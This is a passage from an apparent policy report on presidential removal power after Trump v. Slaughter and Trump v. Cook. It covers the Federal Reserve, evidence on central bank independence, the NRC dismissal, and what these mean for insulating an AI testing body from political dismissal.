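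The position of inferior officers is just as uncertain and affects far more people. The Court upheld limits on removing some of them in 1886 and again in *Morrison*, and it did not overrule either case. But the chain of dependence that Roberts quoted from Madison extends to "the lowest officers". According to Sotomayor, the government did not deny at the hearing that its logic extended to inferior officers and perhaps to career civil servants. The Congressional Research Service also asked whether the President could personally dismiss an inferior officer appointed by a department head. Under the older cases, the power to dismiss normally went with the power to appoint.

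The unresolved question of whether subordinate officials keep their removal protection affects about 1,900 administrative law judges, who hear cases inside agencies. Nearly 1,600 of them work at the Social Security Administration. Price argued in the Yale Journal on Regulation that the protection should survive because subordinates' superiors can usually overrule them, which keeps the President in charge. He also thought that losing it would do more damage than *Slaughter*, because career officials who depend on a salary are easier to threaten than commissioners, who can expect to find another good job if dismissed and may even gain in reputation.

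An AI agency would have the same vulnerability. Engineers would run the evaluations and draft the findings, and the commissioners would mostly see the result. Congress could let the commissioners overrule a chief evaluator but bar them from firing the evaluator over an unwelcome finding. That arrangement should be lawful if the Court accepts Price's reasoning. Commissioners who wanted a different finding would then have to reverse the evaluator openly. But staff may lose protection even without a new ruling. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 regulation moved tens of thousands more government positions, on the ground that they influence policy, into a category without civil service protections.

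### How much changes in practice

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thought the ruling was mistaken but would change little. *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided* (MacCarthy, 2026) argued that presidents already controlled the direction of most commissions by choosing the chair. Under Barack Obama, the chair of the Federal Communications Commission imposed net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat traffic equally, and the chair Trump appointed in his first term promptly repealed them. MacCarthy also pointed out that presidents have long been able to dismiss the head of the Food and Drug Administration. The agency's scientists kept their autonomy because politicians were used to leaving technical questions alone.

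Price was similarly skeptical that the old protection had kept politics out of agencies. He cited a 2023 study in which Neal Devins and David Lewis found little correlation between an agency's legal protection and its reputation for independence. Attorneys General have always served at will, yet until recently they tried to protect prosecutors' judgments from the White House. The FTC had full protection under Joe Biden, but its majority pursued an agenda the White House supported.

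Investors in AI may not need commissioners with removal protection either. Jamison (2026), in *Why Trump v. Slaughter won't scare off AI investment*, disputed the fear that companies would now expect new rules after every election. An agency still has to follow slow procedures to change a rule, courts can strike the rule down, and only Congress can expand the agency's authority. The ruling also does not affect state commissions, which regulate much of the electricity supply that data centers need. Jamison's argument is persuasive about rules that already exist, but less persuasive about whether an agency will keep enforcing them, since officials can drop a case much faster than they can repeal a regulation.

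These writers are probably right about broad policy, which is mostly what they describe, but individual cases are different. Under the old law, a chair whom the President demoted stayed on the commission and kept a vote. MacCarthy acknowledged that the President can now remove any commissioner who seems likely to vote the wrong way, as long as enough members remain for a quorum. That is the threat that matters to someone judging whether one company's model is dangerous. MacCarthy also argued that the FTC's loss of protection puts the agreement on data transfers from the European Union to the United States at risk, because the EU expects countries that receive its citizens' data to have independent privacy regulators.

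Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, expected a larger, gradual change as commissioners who know they can be fired adjust their priorities and their reading of the law. He saw an early sign in the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the commission proposed for public comment on July 1, two days after the ruling. Under the proposal, an AI company could be deceiving consumers if it distorted its system's answers to serve an undisclosed ideological aim.

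The more contentious part was the FTC's (2026) claim, in its announcement, that federal consumer law overrides a state AI law to the extent that the two conflict. Its example was Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the state has since revised, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). The commission conceded that its statute does not expressly override state law, and Branch noted that the commission had traditionally treated federal consumer protection as a minimum on which states could build. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, told the commission that it had no authority to displace state laws. Ferguson said that public comments would help produce a final policy that advanced Trump's goal of American dominance in AI.

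The proposed statement is poor evidence of the ruling's effect because Trump ordered it in December 2025, six months before the decision. Moriarty (2026) noted in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the order gave the commission 90 days, so the statement was at least three months late. A chair chosen by the President might well have complied with the order under the old law too.

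The proposal is better evidence of what the dismissals did. The commission approved it 2–0, with the other three seats empty. If Slaughter and Bedoya had still been there and voted against it, the vote would have been tied, and the proposal would probably have stalled until the Senate confirmed another Republican. Even with a third Republican in place, the two Democrats could have dissented as commissioners, whereas EPIC had to object from outside the commission.

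## Lisa Cook and the Federal Reserve: what counts as cause

Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter without alleging any of the grounds for removal in her statute. He did allege cause against Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, so her case raised the questions of what counts as sufficient cause and who decides, which Slaughter's case did not reach.

Joe Biden appointed Cook in 2022 to finish another governor's term, and then to a full term that ends in 2038. On August 20, 2025, William Pulte, director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, used social media to post a letter to the Attorney General that accused Cook of mortgage fraud. Less than thirty minutes later, Trump posted "Cook must resign, now!!!" He sent her a dismissal letter on August 25, the first time in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history that a president had tried to fire a governor.

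The accusation concerned two loans from 2021, the year before Cook joined the Fed. According to Justice Thomas's dissent in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Cook borrowed $203,000 for a property in Michigan on June 18, and 14 days later she borrowed $540,000 for one in Georgia. In each agreement she said that the property would be her main home for a year. Lenders often charge less interest on a main home, and lying to get the lower rate can be a crime. Trump wrote that she could not have intended to keep both promises, and that her conduct showed at least "gross negligence". Cook denies fraud. Pulte had asked the Justice Department for a criminal investigation, but Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook* reported no sign of one moving forward.

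Cook sued three days after the letter. In September Jia Cobb, a district judge in Washington, ordered the Fed to keep Cook in office while the case continued. Cobb thought "cause" covered only what an official did in office, and that Cook had a constitutional right to a hearing before losing her job. The appeals court refused to suspend the order, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court also refused, 5–4. Unlike Slaughter, Cook therefore kept her seat and her vote throughout.

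### What the ruling settled

The government argued that the Federal Reserve Act lets the President alone decide whether cause exists, without court review. It conceded that a court could step in if a president gave no cause at all. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, replied that a judge must decide what "cause" means before deciding whether a president has given one. Older case law supported him. A Minnesota court wrote in 1893 that judges had reviewed whether the causes given for removal were sufficient since an English decision of 1615. Roberts said that the review would be deferential, but that judges did not have to be more naive than ordinary citizens.

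The government also argued that a court could not keep a dismissed governor in office during the lawsuit. Roberts and Thomas disagreed on this point, and both cited the same 1880 treatise. Thomas quoted its statement that courts of equity, which issue injunctions, do not decide who holds a public office. Roberts quoted a later passage under which those courts could protect the person occupying the office until another court had decided the question. Thomas also pointed out that the Court had never before upheld an injunction against a president's removal of an executive officer.

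Interim reinstatement probably matters more to an official than anything else in the opinion, because Humphrey's estate and the dismissed war claims commissioner both won their cases but recovered only money. But Roberts relied on an old rule that protected people who were still in their posts, and an official who reaches court after a successor has taken over might find it harder to use.

The majority ruled on the narrower ground that Trump had given Cook no proper notice and no chance to reply. The Federal Reserve Act does not mention either requirement. Roberts took them from the Court's statement in *Reagan v. United States* (1901), repeated two years later in *Shurtleff*, that "notice and hearing are essential" where an official serves for a fixed period. He presumed that Congress knew of this rule when it wrote the Act in 1913. An exchange of letters would be enough, but the President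 must explain the evidence, offer some way to respond and set a deadline, and Trump's post did none of these.

Thomas objected that the officials in both of those cases had lost, which made the sentence a passing remark. He also listed more than a dozen statutes in which Congress had expressly required notice or a hearing. Congress passed one of them, the 1935 law creating the National Labor Relations Board, a month before it restored the Fed's removal clause, which it had accidentally dropped two years earlier. Roberts answered that legislators often spell out what courts would have assumed anyway. That is possible, but Thomas's example is awkward for the majority, because the same Congress included the requirement in one statute and left it out of the other within weeks. The drafters of an AI governance body's charter can avoid this dispute by putting the notice, the reply and the deadline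 in the text.

### Pretexts and unfit officials

The government told the Court that cause included any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, as long as it was more than a policy disagreement. Cook argued that it covered only inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance and ineligibility for the post, so private conduct before she took office could never count.

The government's definition would give governors very little protection. A president who wants lower interest rates could not fire a governor for voting against them, but he could have officials search her loans, tax returns and old job applications for a mistake, and then cite it as a concern about her integrity. Roberts warned that "any perceived or alleged misstep (past or present)" could become a pretext. A governor would know this when deciding how to vote, so the threat of removal could influence her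 vote even if no one were dismissed.

Cook says this is what happened to her, and that Trump wants to force the Fed to cut borrowing costs. The speed of his response fits her account, and so does the position of her accuser, Pulte. The President has been able to fire the head of Pulte's agency at will since *Collins v. Yellen*, and Pulte's letter relied on mortgage documents that the agency had obtained. The head of an AI testing body would be exposed in much the same way. People qualified for that job have often worked for AI companies, held shares in them and signed many disclosure forms, and other parts of the government hold some of those records.

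None of this shows that the accusation against Cook is false. A president can have both a bad motive and a good reason for removing an official. The Court said the key issue was whether the stated cause implies "an unfitness for the place" or is just a way to get a "more congenial" replacement, but it did not say what should happen when both are true. An official who had quarreled with the President would be very hard to dismiss for any cause if a bad motive always defeated a removal, and presidents would have a strong incentive to look for mistakes if it never did.

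Cook's definition has the opposite weakness. A governor who committed a large fraud before taking office, but was found out only after the Senate confirmed her, would keep the job for up to 14 years unless Congress impeached her. Judge Gregory Katsas, who dissented in the appeals court, called fraud "an excellent reason for removal". Thomas thought that the conduct alleged against Cook would be enough to dismiss a loan officer at a bank. An AI evaluator found to have falsified safety results for a previous employer might have done nothing wrong in the new post, but no one would have much reason to trust their later results.

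The Court rejected both definitions and said that cause requires a "substantial threshold". Whether a case meets it depends at least partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. An old parking fine would be neither serious nor related enough. Cook's case is less clear. The connection to her work is easy to argue, because governors supervise banks and she allegedly lied to lenders. How serious her conduct was depends on facts that no court has found, such as whether she deliberately made a false statement, made a careless mistake or changed her plans.

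This threshold may not carry over to other bodies. Roberts said that any definition of cause for the Fed must reflect its "unique historical status and role", and he relied on its freedom from congressional budgets and its need to appear independent. "For cause" could therefore give weaker protection in another body's charter. Drafters who use the phrase would do better to add that the misconduct must be serious and bear on the official's fitness for the work, whenever it took place.

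### The second attempt to remove her

The ruling did not decide whether Trump can lawfully remove Cook. The mortgage documents were not in the record. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the answer will largely depend on the facts. The Court also left open the exact meaning of cause, how far judges should defer to the President's view of the evidence, and whether the Constitution itself entitles a governor to a hearing. Thomas would have presumed that the President's facts were right. In a footnote, Roberts explained that Cobb's order blocked only the dismissal letter of August 2025 and that Trump was free to try again to remove her.

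Trump did so within weeks. In August the White House told Cook that Trump was considering firing her and demanded a response, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. In October he set up a committee to investigate the accusation and announced an early November hearing that she "shall" attend, PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported. The White House called it a committee of inquiry, the same phrase Roberts had used for the panel that President William Howard Taft convened before deciding whether to fire two customs officials. Roberts cited that panel as an example of more process than the law requires.

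All three members of the committee reviewing the mortgage allegations against Cook owe their posts to Trump. Kevin Hassett advises him on the economy, Keith Sonderling is his choice for Labor Secretary, and Andrea Lucas heads the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased", objected to Hassett in particular, and asked for a delay, according to Betz (2026), *Lisa Cook's lawyer challenges impartiality of Trump panel reviewing Fed mortgage allegations*. On November 3 the administration warned Cook that the committee might draw "adverse inferences" if she did not attend its hearing. She refused on November 17. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) quoted her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, who called the committee a façade for a "predetermined decision". The new hearing date is December 14, according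 to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Governor Lisa Cook refuses White House hearing on Dec. 14* (2026). The committee will then recommend whether there is cause to fire her.

On paper, the committee seems to offer much of what the Court asked for, since Cook knows the accusation and has a date to answer it. The Court did not require that someone neutral hear her. Requiring a neutral decision would have been hard, because the statute gives that decision to the President, and this President announced his more than a year ago. Her refusal is risky because a judge may conclude that she turned down the opportunity she won in June. She can reply that a hearing with a fixed outcome is not an opportunity to respond, but the Court did not settle that question in June.

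The notice requirement has delayed Cook's removal by more than a year and may make the evidence public, but it probably cannot stop a president who is willing to follow the procedure. If Trump fires her again, her protection will depend on how strictly judges apply the threshold for cause. An AI body's charter could add a safeguard that the Federal Reserve Act lacks by requiring that the facts be established before any removal by someone the remover cannot dismiss, such as a retired judge.

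### The First and Second Banks as precedent

The government did not challenge the Fed's removal protection in Cook's case, but Thomas did, and Roberts responded with the history of national banking. In 1791 the First Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States, controlled by private stockholders. Alexander Hamilton had argued that under public direction the mere "suspicion" of political manipulation would erode the bank's credit. Congress let the charter lapse in 1811, faced severe financial trouble after the War of 1812, and chartered the Second Bank in 1816. Andrew Jackson vetoed its renewal in 1832, and five financial panics followed before Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. In Roberts's view, the Fed follows the early banks' principle that monetary policy should be free from political interference.

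Thomas thought the comparison was ahistorical because the early banks did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or act as lender of last resort. Paul Warburg, whom he called the architect of the Federal Reserve Act, admired Germany's Reichsbank and thought little of the American tradition. The Fed's Board can write rules for commercial banks, fine them up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting requirements, and ban individuals from the industry. The Court had ruled the same day that officials with this kind of power must serve at will, so Thomas accused the majority of endorsing "a contradiction".

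Roberts conceded that the Fed is more powerful than its predecessors, but said that a central bank need not be "trapped in amber". He cited a book on the national bank controversy that describes the early banks as a watchdog over state banks. That supports his argument somewhat, although a large bank can restrain smaller ones through ordinary dealings, without any power to punish them.

By his own account, the early directors were independent because private stockholders chose them. The President appointed five of the Second Bank's 25 directors and could remove them. Those five were the closest equivalent in 1816 to a Fed governor, who is also a presidential appointee, and they had no such independence. The early banks are a better precedent for the Fed's twelve regional banks, which commercial banks own, than for Cook's seat on the Board.

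Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected mainly to the timing. She thought the Court had no need to discuss whether the protection was constitutional, since the government accepted it, and she criticized the majority for answering questions that lower courts had barely considered. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, made a similar complaint. Kavanaugh replied that silence would be dangerous after *Slaughter*, because a president might think he could dismiss several governors at once, and the economy could suffer before the question was settled. The Congressional Research Service treats the constitutionality of the protection as part of what the Court held, even though the case was only about an interim order.

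The three *Slaughter* dissenters, Sotomayor, Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, made up most of the majority for Cook. They could join it without relying on the early banks because they think Congress may protect commissioners generally. Kagan had written for all three in *Wilcox* that the Fed's independence rests on the same foundation as that of the other agencies, largely *Humphrey's Executor*. If she was right, the Court removed the main legal basis for the Fed's independence on the same day it declared that independence secure. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, noted that concurring and dissenting justices had also asked how much executive power the Fed may use while its governors are protected.

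Only Roberts and Kavanaugh voted both to end the FTC's removal protection and to uphold the Fed's. Thomas rejected the Fed exception, while Barrett, Alito and Gorsuch did not commit either way. Another body seeking the same exception would have to persuade at least some of these six.

### Whether an AI body could claim a founding-era ancestor

The best argument for an AI body starts from how loose the bank comparison is. If a privately run bank can be the historical precedent for an agency that fines and bans people, the two evidently don't need the same powers, and a shared principle may be enough. Hamilton's principle was that some public work loses its value once people suspect that politicians control it. This applies well to AI testing, because a finding that a frontier model is safe is worth little if the public thinks the White House ordered it. Congress could strengthen the comparison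 by copying the First Bank's structure and chartering a testing corporation with a public purpose, private members and directors whom the members elect.

Congress also placed some early safety inspections outside the President's direct control. In 1838 it required inspections of steamboat hulls and boilers and let federal judges choose the inspectors. But that was almost fifty years after the Constitution took effect, too late to show what the founders accepted, and the inspectors did not run an independent commission.

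The majority, however, described its principle as one about monetary policy. A broader principle, that agencies must be free from the suspicion of political control, would have preserved the FTC's removal protection too, since a company under investigation has just as much reason to worry that the President is directing the case. Kavanaugh relied on a distinct tradition of central bank independence that has long existed alongside the President's powers, and a new AI commission would have no comparable tradition. Roberts added in a footnote that the ruling does not suggest Congress could give the Fed itself new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". If the Fed's own exception may not cover such powers, it is unlikely to cover an unrelated agency.

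The case against removal protection is much stronger for any AI regulator that can bind companies. The chartered testing corporation has a better chance of justifying that protection, but mainly because its directors might exercise no executive power, in which case they would not need the Federal Reserve exception.

The same footnote makes it risky for Congress to put AI regulation inside the Fed to take advantage of the governors' removal protection. Licensing frontier models has little to do with interest rates or the money supply. But the Court upheld the Fed with its existing enforcement powers, so the governors can presumably keep their protection while supervising how banks use AI in lending and trading.

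## What protecting central bankers has done to inflation

The Supreme Court kept the Federal Reserve's removal protection mainly because of the history of American banking. Economists usually defend such protection by its results, which are easier to study for central banks than for other protected bodies because almost every country has a central bank and publishes an inflation rate. Their theory rests on time inconsistency, the problem behind Paul Tucker's point about politicians' promises of low inflation. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon built the standard model of inflation around it in 1983.

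### Why a promise of low inflation fails

In a simple version of the model, output rises above normal only when inflation is higher than people expected:

*y* = *y*ₙ + *b*(π − πᵉ)

Here *y* is output, *y*ₙ is its normal level, π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed on wages. If prices rise faster than that, labor becomes cheaper for firms and they produce more. The number *b* measures how much more. The government dislikes inflation but wants output to exceed its normal level by an amount *k*, perhaps because an election is near. It tries to make this loss as small as possible:

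*L* = ½π² + ½λ(*y* − *y*ₙ − *k*)²

The weight λ measures how much the government cares about output compared with inflation. Suppose λ is 0.5, *b* is 1 and *k* is 4 percent, and everyone believes a promise of zero inflation. If the government keeps the promise, its loss is 4. If it breaks the promise and allows inflation of 1.33 percent, output rises by 1.33 percent and the loss falls to about 2.7.

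People who understand this will not expect zero inflation. If they expect 1.33 percent, the government's best choice becomes about 1.8 percent, and expectations have to rise again. The process stops when people have guessed correctly, so that π = πᵉ, and the harm from slightly more inflation, π, equals the benefit, λ*b*(*k* − *b*(π − πᵉ)). That gives π = λ*bk*, or 2 percent. Output is back at its normal level because nobody was surprised, and the loss is 6.

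Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 remedy was to give the decision to a "conservative" central banker who cares less about output than society does. If the banker's weight on output, λ, is 0.125, the banker chooses inflation of 0.5 percent. Output is the same as before, and the loss, still measured with society's λ of 0.5, falls from 6 to about 4.1. Rogoff also found that this banker does too little to cushion output after an unexpected shock, such as a jump in oil prices, so society should not pick someone who cares only about inflation.

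The remedy needs some form of removal protection, because people will expect 2 percent inflation again if ministers can replace the banker after workers and firms have agreed on wages. But protection won't lower inflation if the government appoints someone who shares its λ of 0.5, since a banker with that λ produces 2 percent even when ministers can't remove them.

Governments may not always want a central banker who is soft on inflation. Dziuda and Pflueger (2025) modeled a government trying to win elections and found that a central bank tough on inflation improves the government's chances. Such a government might choose a banker more averse to inflation than is good for society.

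### Comparing countries

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 OECD countries, using inflation figures for 1955 to 1988. Countries whose politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Political control made little visible difference to growth or unemployment, as the model predicts. But the sample was small, and most of the countries were rich and stable.

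Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, covered 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. They scored each central bank's charter from 0 to 1 on 16 legal features and combined the scores into an index. A charter scored 0 on dismissal if it let the executive remove the governor unconditionally, and 0.83 if it allowed removal only for reasons unrelated to policy. They also counted how often the governor changed, reasoning that a government that frequently replaces governors can keep choosing obedient ones.

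Among industrial countries, those with higher scores for legal central bank independence tended to have lower inflation. The estimate implies that moving from Japan's score to West Germany's would lower inflation by about three percentage points a year, although the two countries had the same rate in the 1980s. The result came almost entirely from legal limits on central bank lending to the government. The rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal made no significant contribution. Because these features tend to occur together, their separate effects are hard to estimate, and a dismissal clause may still have helped. The study therefore supports central bank independence in general but provides hardly any evidence that the dismissal clause itself lowers inflation.

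In developing countries, the law had no detectable relationship with inflation, but the turnover of central bank governors did. The estimate implies that if a country replaced its governor every two and a half years instead of every five, its money would lose roughly six percentage points more of its value each year.

The figures for the 1980s show how far practice could differ from the law. The inflation rates here are ordinary percentages, converted from the logarithms that Cukierman and colleagues used.

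| Country | Legal independence (0 to 1) | New governors per year | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.1 | 3% |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.0 | about 320% |
| Iceland | 0.34 | 0.0 | 38% |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.3 | 3% |

Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but governors traditionally offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. From 1950 to 1989 they lasted about a year on average. Iceland did not change its governor in the 1980s, yet it had the highest inflation of any industrial country in the study. Cukierman and colleagues noted that a subservient governor may stay for a long time.

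### Reverse causation and national preferences

Governors can also lose their jobs because inflation is high, so turnover may be partly a result of inflation. Cukierman and colleagues tested for this and found that frequent turnover in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, and that high inflation predicted more turnover. They described a vicious circle in which inflation discredits the bank and makes it easier to pressure.

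Later work was less favorable to the turnover measure. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008), in *Does high inflation cause central bankers to lose their job?*, studied governors in 137 countries and found that inflation, elections and political instability all made replacement more likely. Once they allowed for inflation's effect on turnover, turnover no longer explained differences in inflation. Their later paper, *When is a central bank governor replaced?* (2010), found that elections and political instability predicted removal before the end of the legal term, but inflation did not. It is therefore unsettled whether governors lose their jobs for failing, but much clearer that they lose them when politics changes.

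Another weakness of the legal index is that voters who hate inflation may elect politicians who both keep it low and make the central bank independent by law. In that case, as the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* put it, the studies have found only the proximate reason for low inflation. Japan kept inflation low without a legally independent central bank, because the finance ministry, which had strong influence over the bank, was itself unusually hostile to inflation. The link between independence and inflation also turned out to be fragile. It was weak or absent when re-estimated with the 1992 data and a newer index in a column on VoxEU, an economics site.

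### Politicians who appoint instead of dismissing

Economists have since tried to get around these problems by looking at individual governors. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, examined 317 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They used biographies, press coverage and the answers of 262 economists to judge how close each governor was to the government. Legal reforms, including reforms of the dismissal rules, did not produce more independent governors. Where the bank also controlled monetary policy, reforms meant to insulate the governor were associated with more political appointments.

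They explained this with the "seesaw effect", an idea from *When Does Policy Reform Work?* by Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008). If a reform removes one means of control but leaves the politics unchanged, politicians use another. A moderately more independent governor (one standard deviation on their scale) was associated with inflation about half a percentage point lower. Ioannidou and colleagues warned that the causation might run the other way here too, since governments may appoint allies when inflation and debt are already high.

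A protective statute does not always prevent removal. Turkey's central bank was independent by law when President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan feuded with it over interest rates. One governor lasted 16 months and the next four.

Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, read news reports on 132 changes of governor in 28 economies since 2000. They classed 38 percent as politically motivated, because the government had either pushed out the old governor or picked the new one for political reasons. The share was 48 percent in emerging markets and 13 percent in advanced economies, and it had almost no correlation with legal independence. Interest rates fell and inflation rose after politically motivated changes, compared with months without a change.

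Forecasts of long-term inflation rose within two years by a percentage point more than in comparable countries when the new governor favored unconventional policies, such as helping to finance the government. They did not move when a political change brought in a conventional governor. Classifying motives from newspapers takes judgment. A government that wants looser monetary policy may also do other things that raise prices, although the economists found no sign that forecasters expected looser budgets.

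### Pressure on the Federal Reserve

Research on the United States has had to measure political pressure because there were no dismissals to study before Cook's. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) counts more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials in presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 of them and Bill Clinton had 6.

A president may call the Fed for advice in a recession, so contact is not always pressure. Drechsel therefore relied on the second half of 1971, when Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election and spoke with the Fed chair, Arthur Burns, 34 times. Drechsel used a statistical model to look across the whole period for shocks that raised contacts, cut interest rates and raised prices, and he required such a shock to explain most of the 1971 spike in contacts. Ten extra contacts in a quarter lowered interest rates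 by about one percentage point and left prices about 4 percent higher several years later. Half of Nixon's pressure for six months would be 17 contacts, which in proportion would raise prices by about 7 percent.

The estimate is quite uncertain. Drechsel assumed that prices would rise in the first two quarters, so his finding is only that the rise kept growing afterward, and the statistical margins around it are wide. The Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates also broke down in 1971. To check whether this explained the result, he estimated a general 1971 inflation shock without the contact data, and in that estimate prices rose only briefly.

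Drechsel found no clear gain in output from pressure on the Fed, whereas Bolhuis and colleagues found that growth picked up for a while after a political change of governor. Both findings are consistent with the simple model, in which inflation raises output as long as it surprises people. Drechsel suspected that pressure on the Fed brings no gain because the public can see it happening.

For-cause protection did not help in the best-documented case of political pressure on the Fed. Burns had the same protection as a governor that Lisa Cook has now, but he was also a Republican and a friend of Nixon's, and he reportedly gave in to the president's pressure.

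### How markets reacted to the removal attempts

Financial markets provide a faster but cruder measure. If investors expect a dismissal to lower interest rates now and raise inflation later, yields on short-term government bonds should fall and yields on long-term bonds should rise.

That happened on August 26, 2025, the day after Trump's letter dismissing Cook. By the close, the two-year yield had fallen by 0.04 percentage points and the 30-year yield had risen by 0.03, according to the financial firm Derivative Path. Reuters' *Longer-dated US Treasuries rise, dollar falls as Trump's Fed battle fuels concern* (2025) reported that the dollar fell and stocks barely moved. Even these small changes had other causes. A strong auction of two-year bonds helped push down the short-term yield, and long-term French and British bonds had already lost value, according to Bloomberg's *US 30-Year Bonds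 Extend 2025 Slide on Fed Threat* (2025).

Threats against Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, had a larger effect on stocks. In July 2025 the S&P 500 fell 0.6 percent in about an hour on reports that Trump would fire him, before Trump denied it (Fortune, 2025). Stock prices are hard to interpret, however, because shareholders like lower interest rates. *Investors are salivating over rate cuts* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that, for this reason, some investors welcomed the attempt to remove Cook.

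A small reaction doesn't show that investors thought removal was harmless. Cook was one of seven governors, she had said she would not leave, and the courts might well side with her. Investors' reaction to the second attempt to remove her is even harder to judge from prices, because the attempt has moved slowly and given them no single surprise to react to.

*Jawboning the Fed* (2026), which measured public pressure day by day from the late Reagan years to Trump's second term, found no response in the inflation rates implied by market prices. That fits the Cook episode better than it fits Drechsel's results. But Drechsel found that inflation forecasts reacted only after a long delay, which a daily study would miss.

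### Which conditions hold for AI oversight

In AI policy, much as in the inflation model, governments are tempted to break their promises. Suppose a government announces that it will block any AI model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. A company spends billions of dollars on a model that then narrowly fails. The money is already spent, investors and ministers want the product, and the harm is only a possibility, so the government is tempted to grant a waiver. Companies that foresee the waiver have less reason to spend on safety beforehand, so more models fail. A tester who worries more about the danger than ministers do, and whom ministers cannot dismiss, could make companies less likely to expect a waiver.

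However, delegating to a cautious AI tester has a larger downside than delegating to a conservative central banker. In the inflation model, society gives up no output on average by delegating, because inflation that everyone expects does not raise output. Blocking a harmless AI model deprives people of its benefits even if everyone saw the decision coming. The case for insulating an AI official therefore depends on how often that official would be wrong, a factor that can be left out of the simple inflation model.

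An AI official's mistakes are also harder to identify than a central banker's. Anyone can compare inflation with a central bank's target. An AI tester, who already came closer than a regulator to meeting Tucker's criteria, can be judged almost as easily if a legislature names the test and the passing score. Central banks often divide the work this way, with politicians setting the goal and the bank choosing how to reach it. But a test score is only a proxy for safety, and companies can train their models to do well on a familiar test. Most central banks also lacked a single clear goal when economists began comparing them. Cukierman and colleagues found only two charters, West Germany's and the Philippines', with an unequivocal mandate for stable prices.

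Feedback on monetary policy is only relatively quick. Inflation figures come out every month, but the price increases that Drechsel estimated took years to build up. For AI, the speed of feedback depends on the question. Another laboratory can rerun a test within days if it has access to the model, which would expose a tester who had altered a result under pressure. Whether the passing score was right may become clear only after a disaster, or never. If no disaster happens, the public can't tell whether the tester was competent, lucky or much too strict.

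Central bankers are protected from removal partly by their record. A governor who has kept prices stable for years is hard to dismiss, whatever the statute allows. An AI tester whose successes are invisible would build that kind of reputation slowly, if at all, and so would need more legal protection. The lack of a record also makes it harder to justify removing a bad tester. A legislature could respond by requiring outside experts to repeat a sample of the tests, which would give both the tester and any critics evidence about the quality of its work.

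A central bank that sets interest rates too low can raise them at its next meeting, although it may take a recession to bring inflation back down. Some AI decisions are about as easy to reverse. A regulator can lift a delay, and a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. But once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can't recall the copies people have made. If a government dismissed a tester in order to approve such a release, a court could later reinstate the tester, but the weights would still be public. An AI tester would therefore have even more need than Cook did of the interim protection that kept her in her post.

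## Two technical safety bodies under political control: the nuclear regulator and CAISI

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, and Congress gave its members the same three-part removal protection as FTC commissioners. CAISI, which tests AI for the Commerce Department, has never had a removal clause or a statute of its own. Since 2025 the Trump administration has replaced leaders at both. It has also changed who reviews their work and how much of it the public sees. Removal protection does much less to prevent those changes than to prevent dismissals.

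### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

Until the mid-1970s, a single agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974 and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened the next year. Its five members serve five-year terms, one of which ends each June 30, and no party may hold more than three seats.

On Friday, June 13, 2025, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member and former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Senate had confirmed Hanson in 2024 to a term that ran through 2029, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reported that no president had fired an NRC commissioner before. NPR's *President Trump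 fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) quoted the email, which told Hanson only that his position "is terminated effective immediately". A White House spokeswoman said organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". Roosevelt gave Humphrey much the same reason in 1933, and it is not one of the three grounds for removal.

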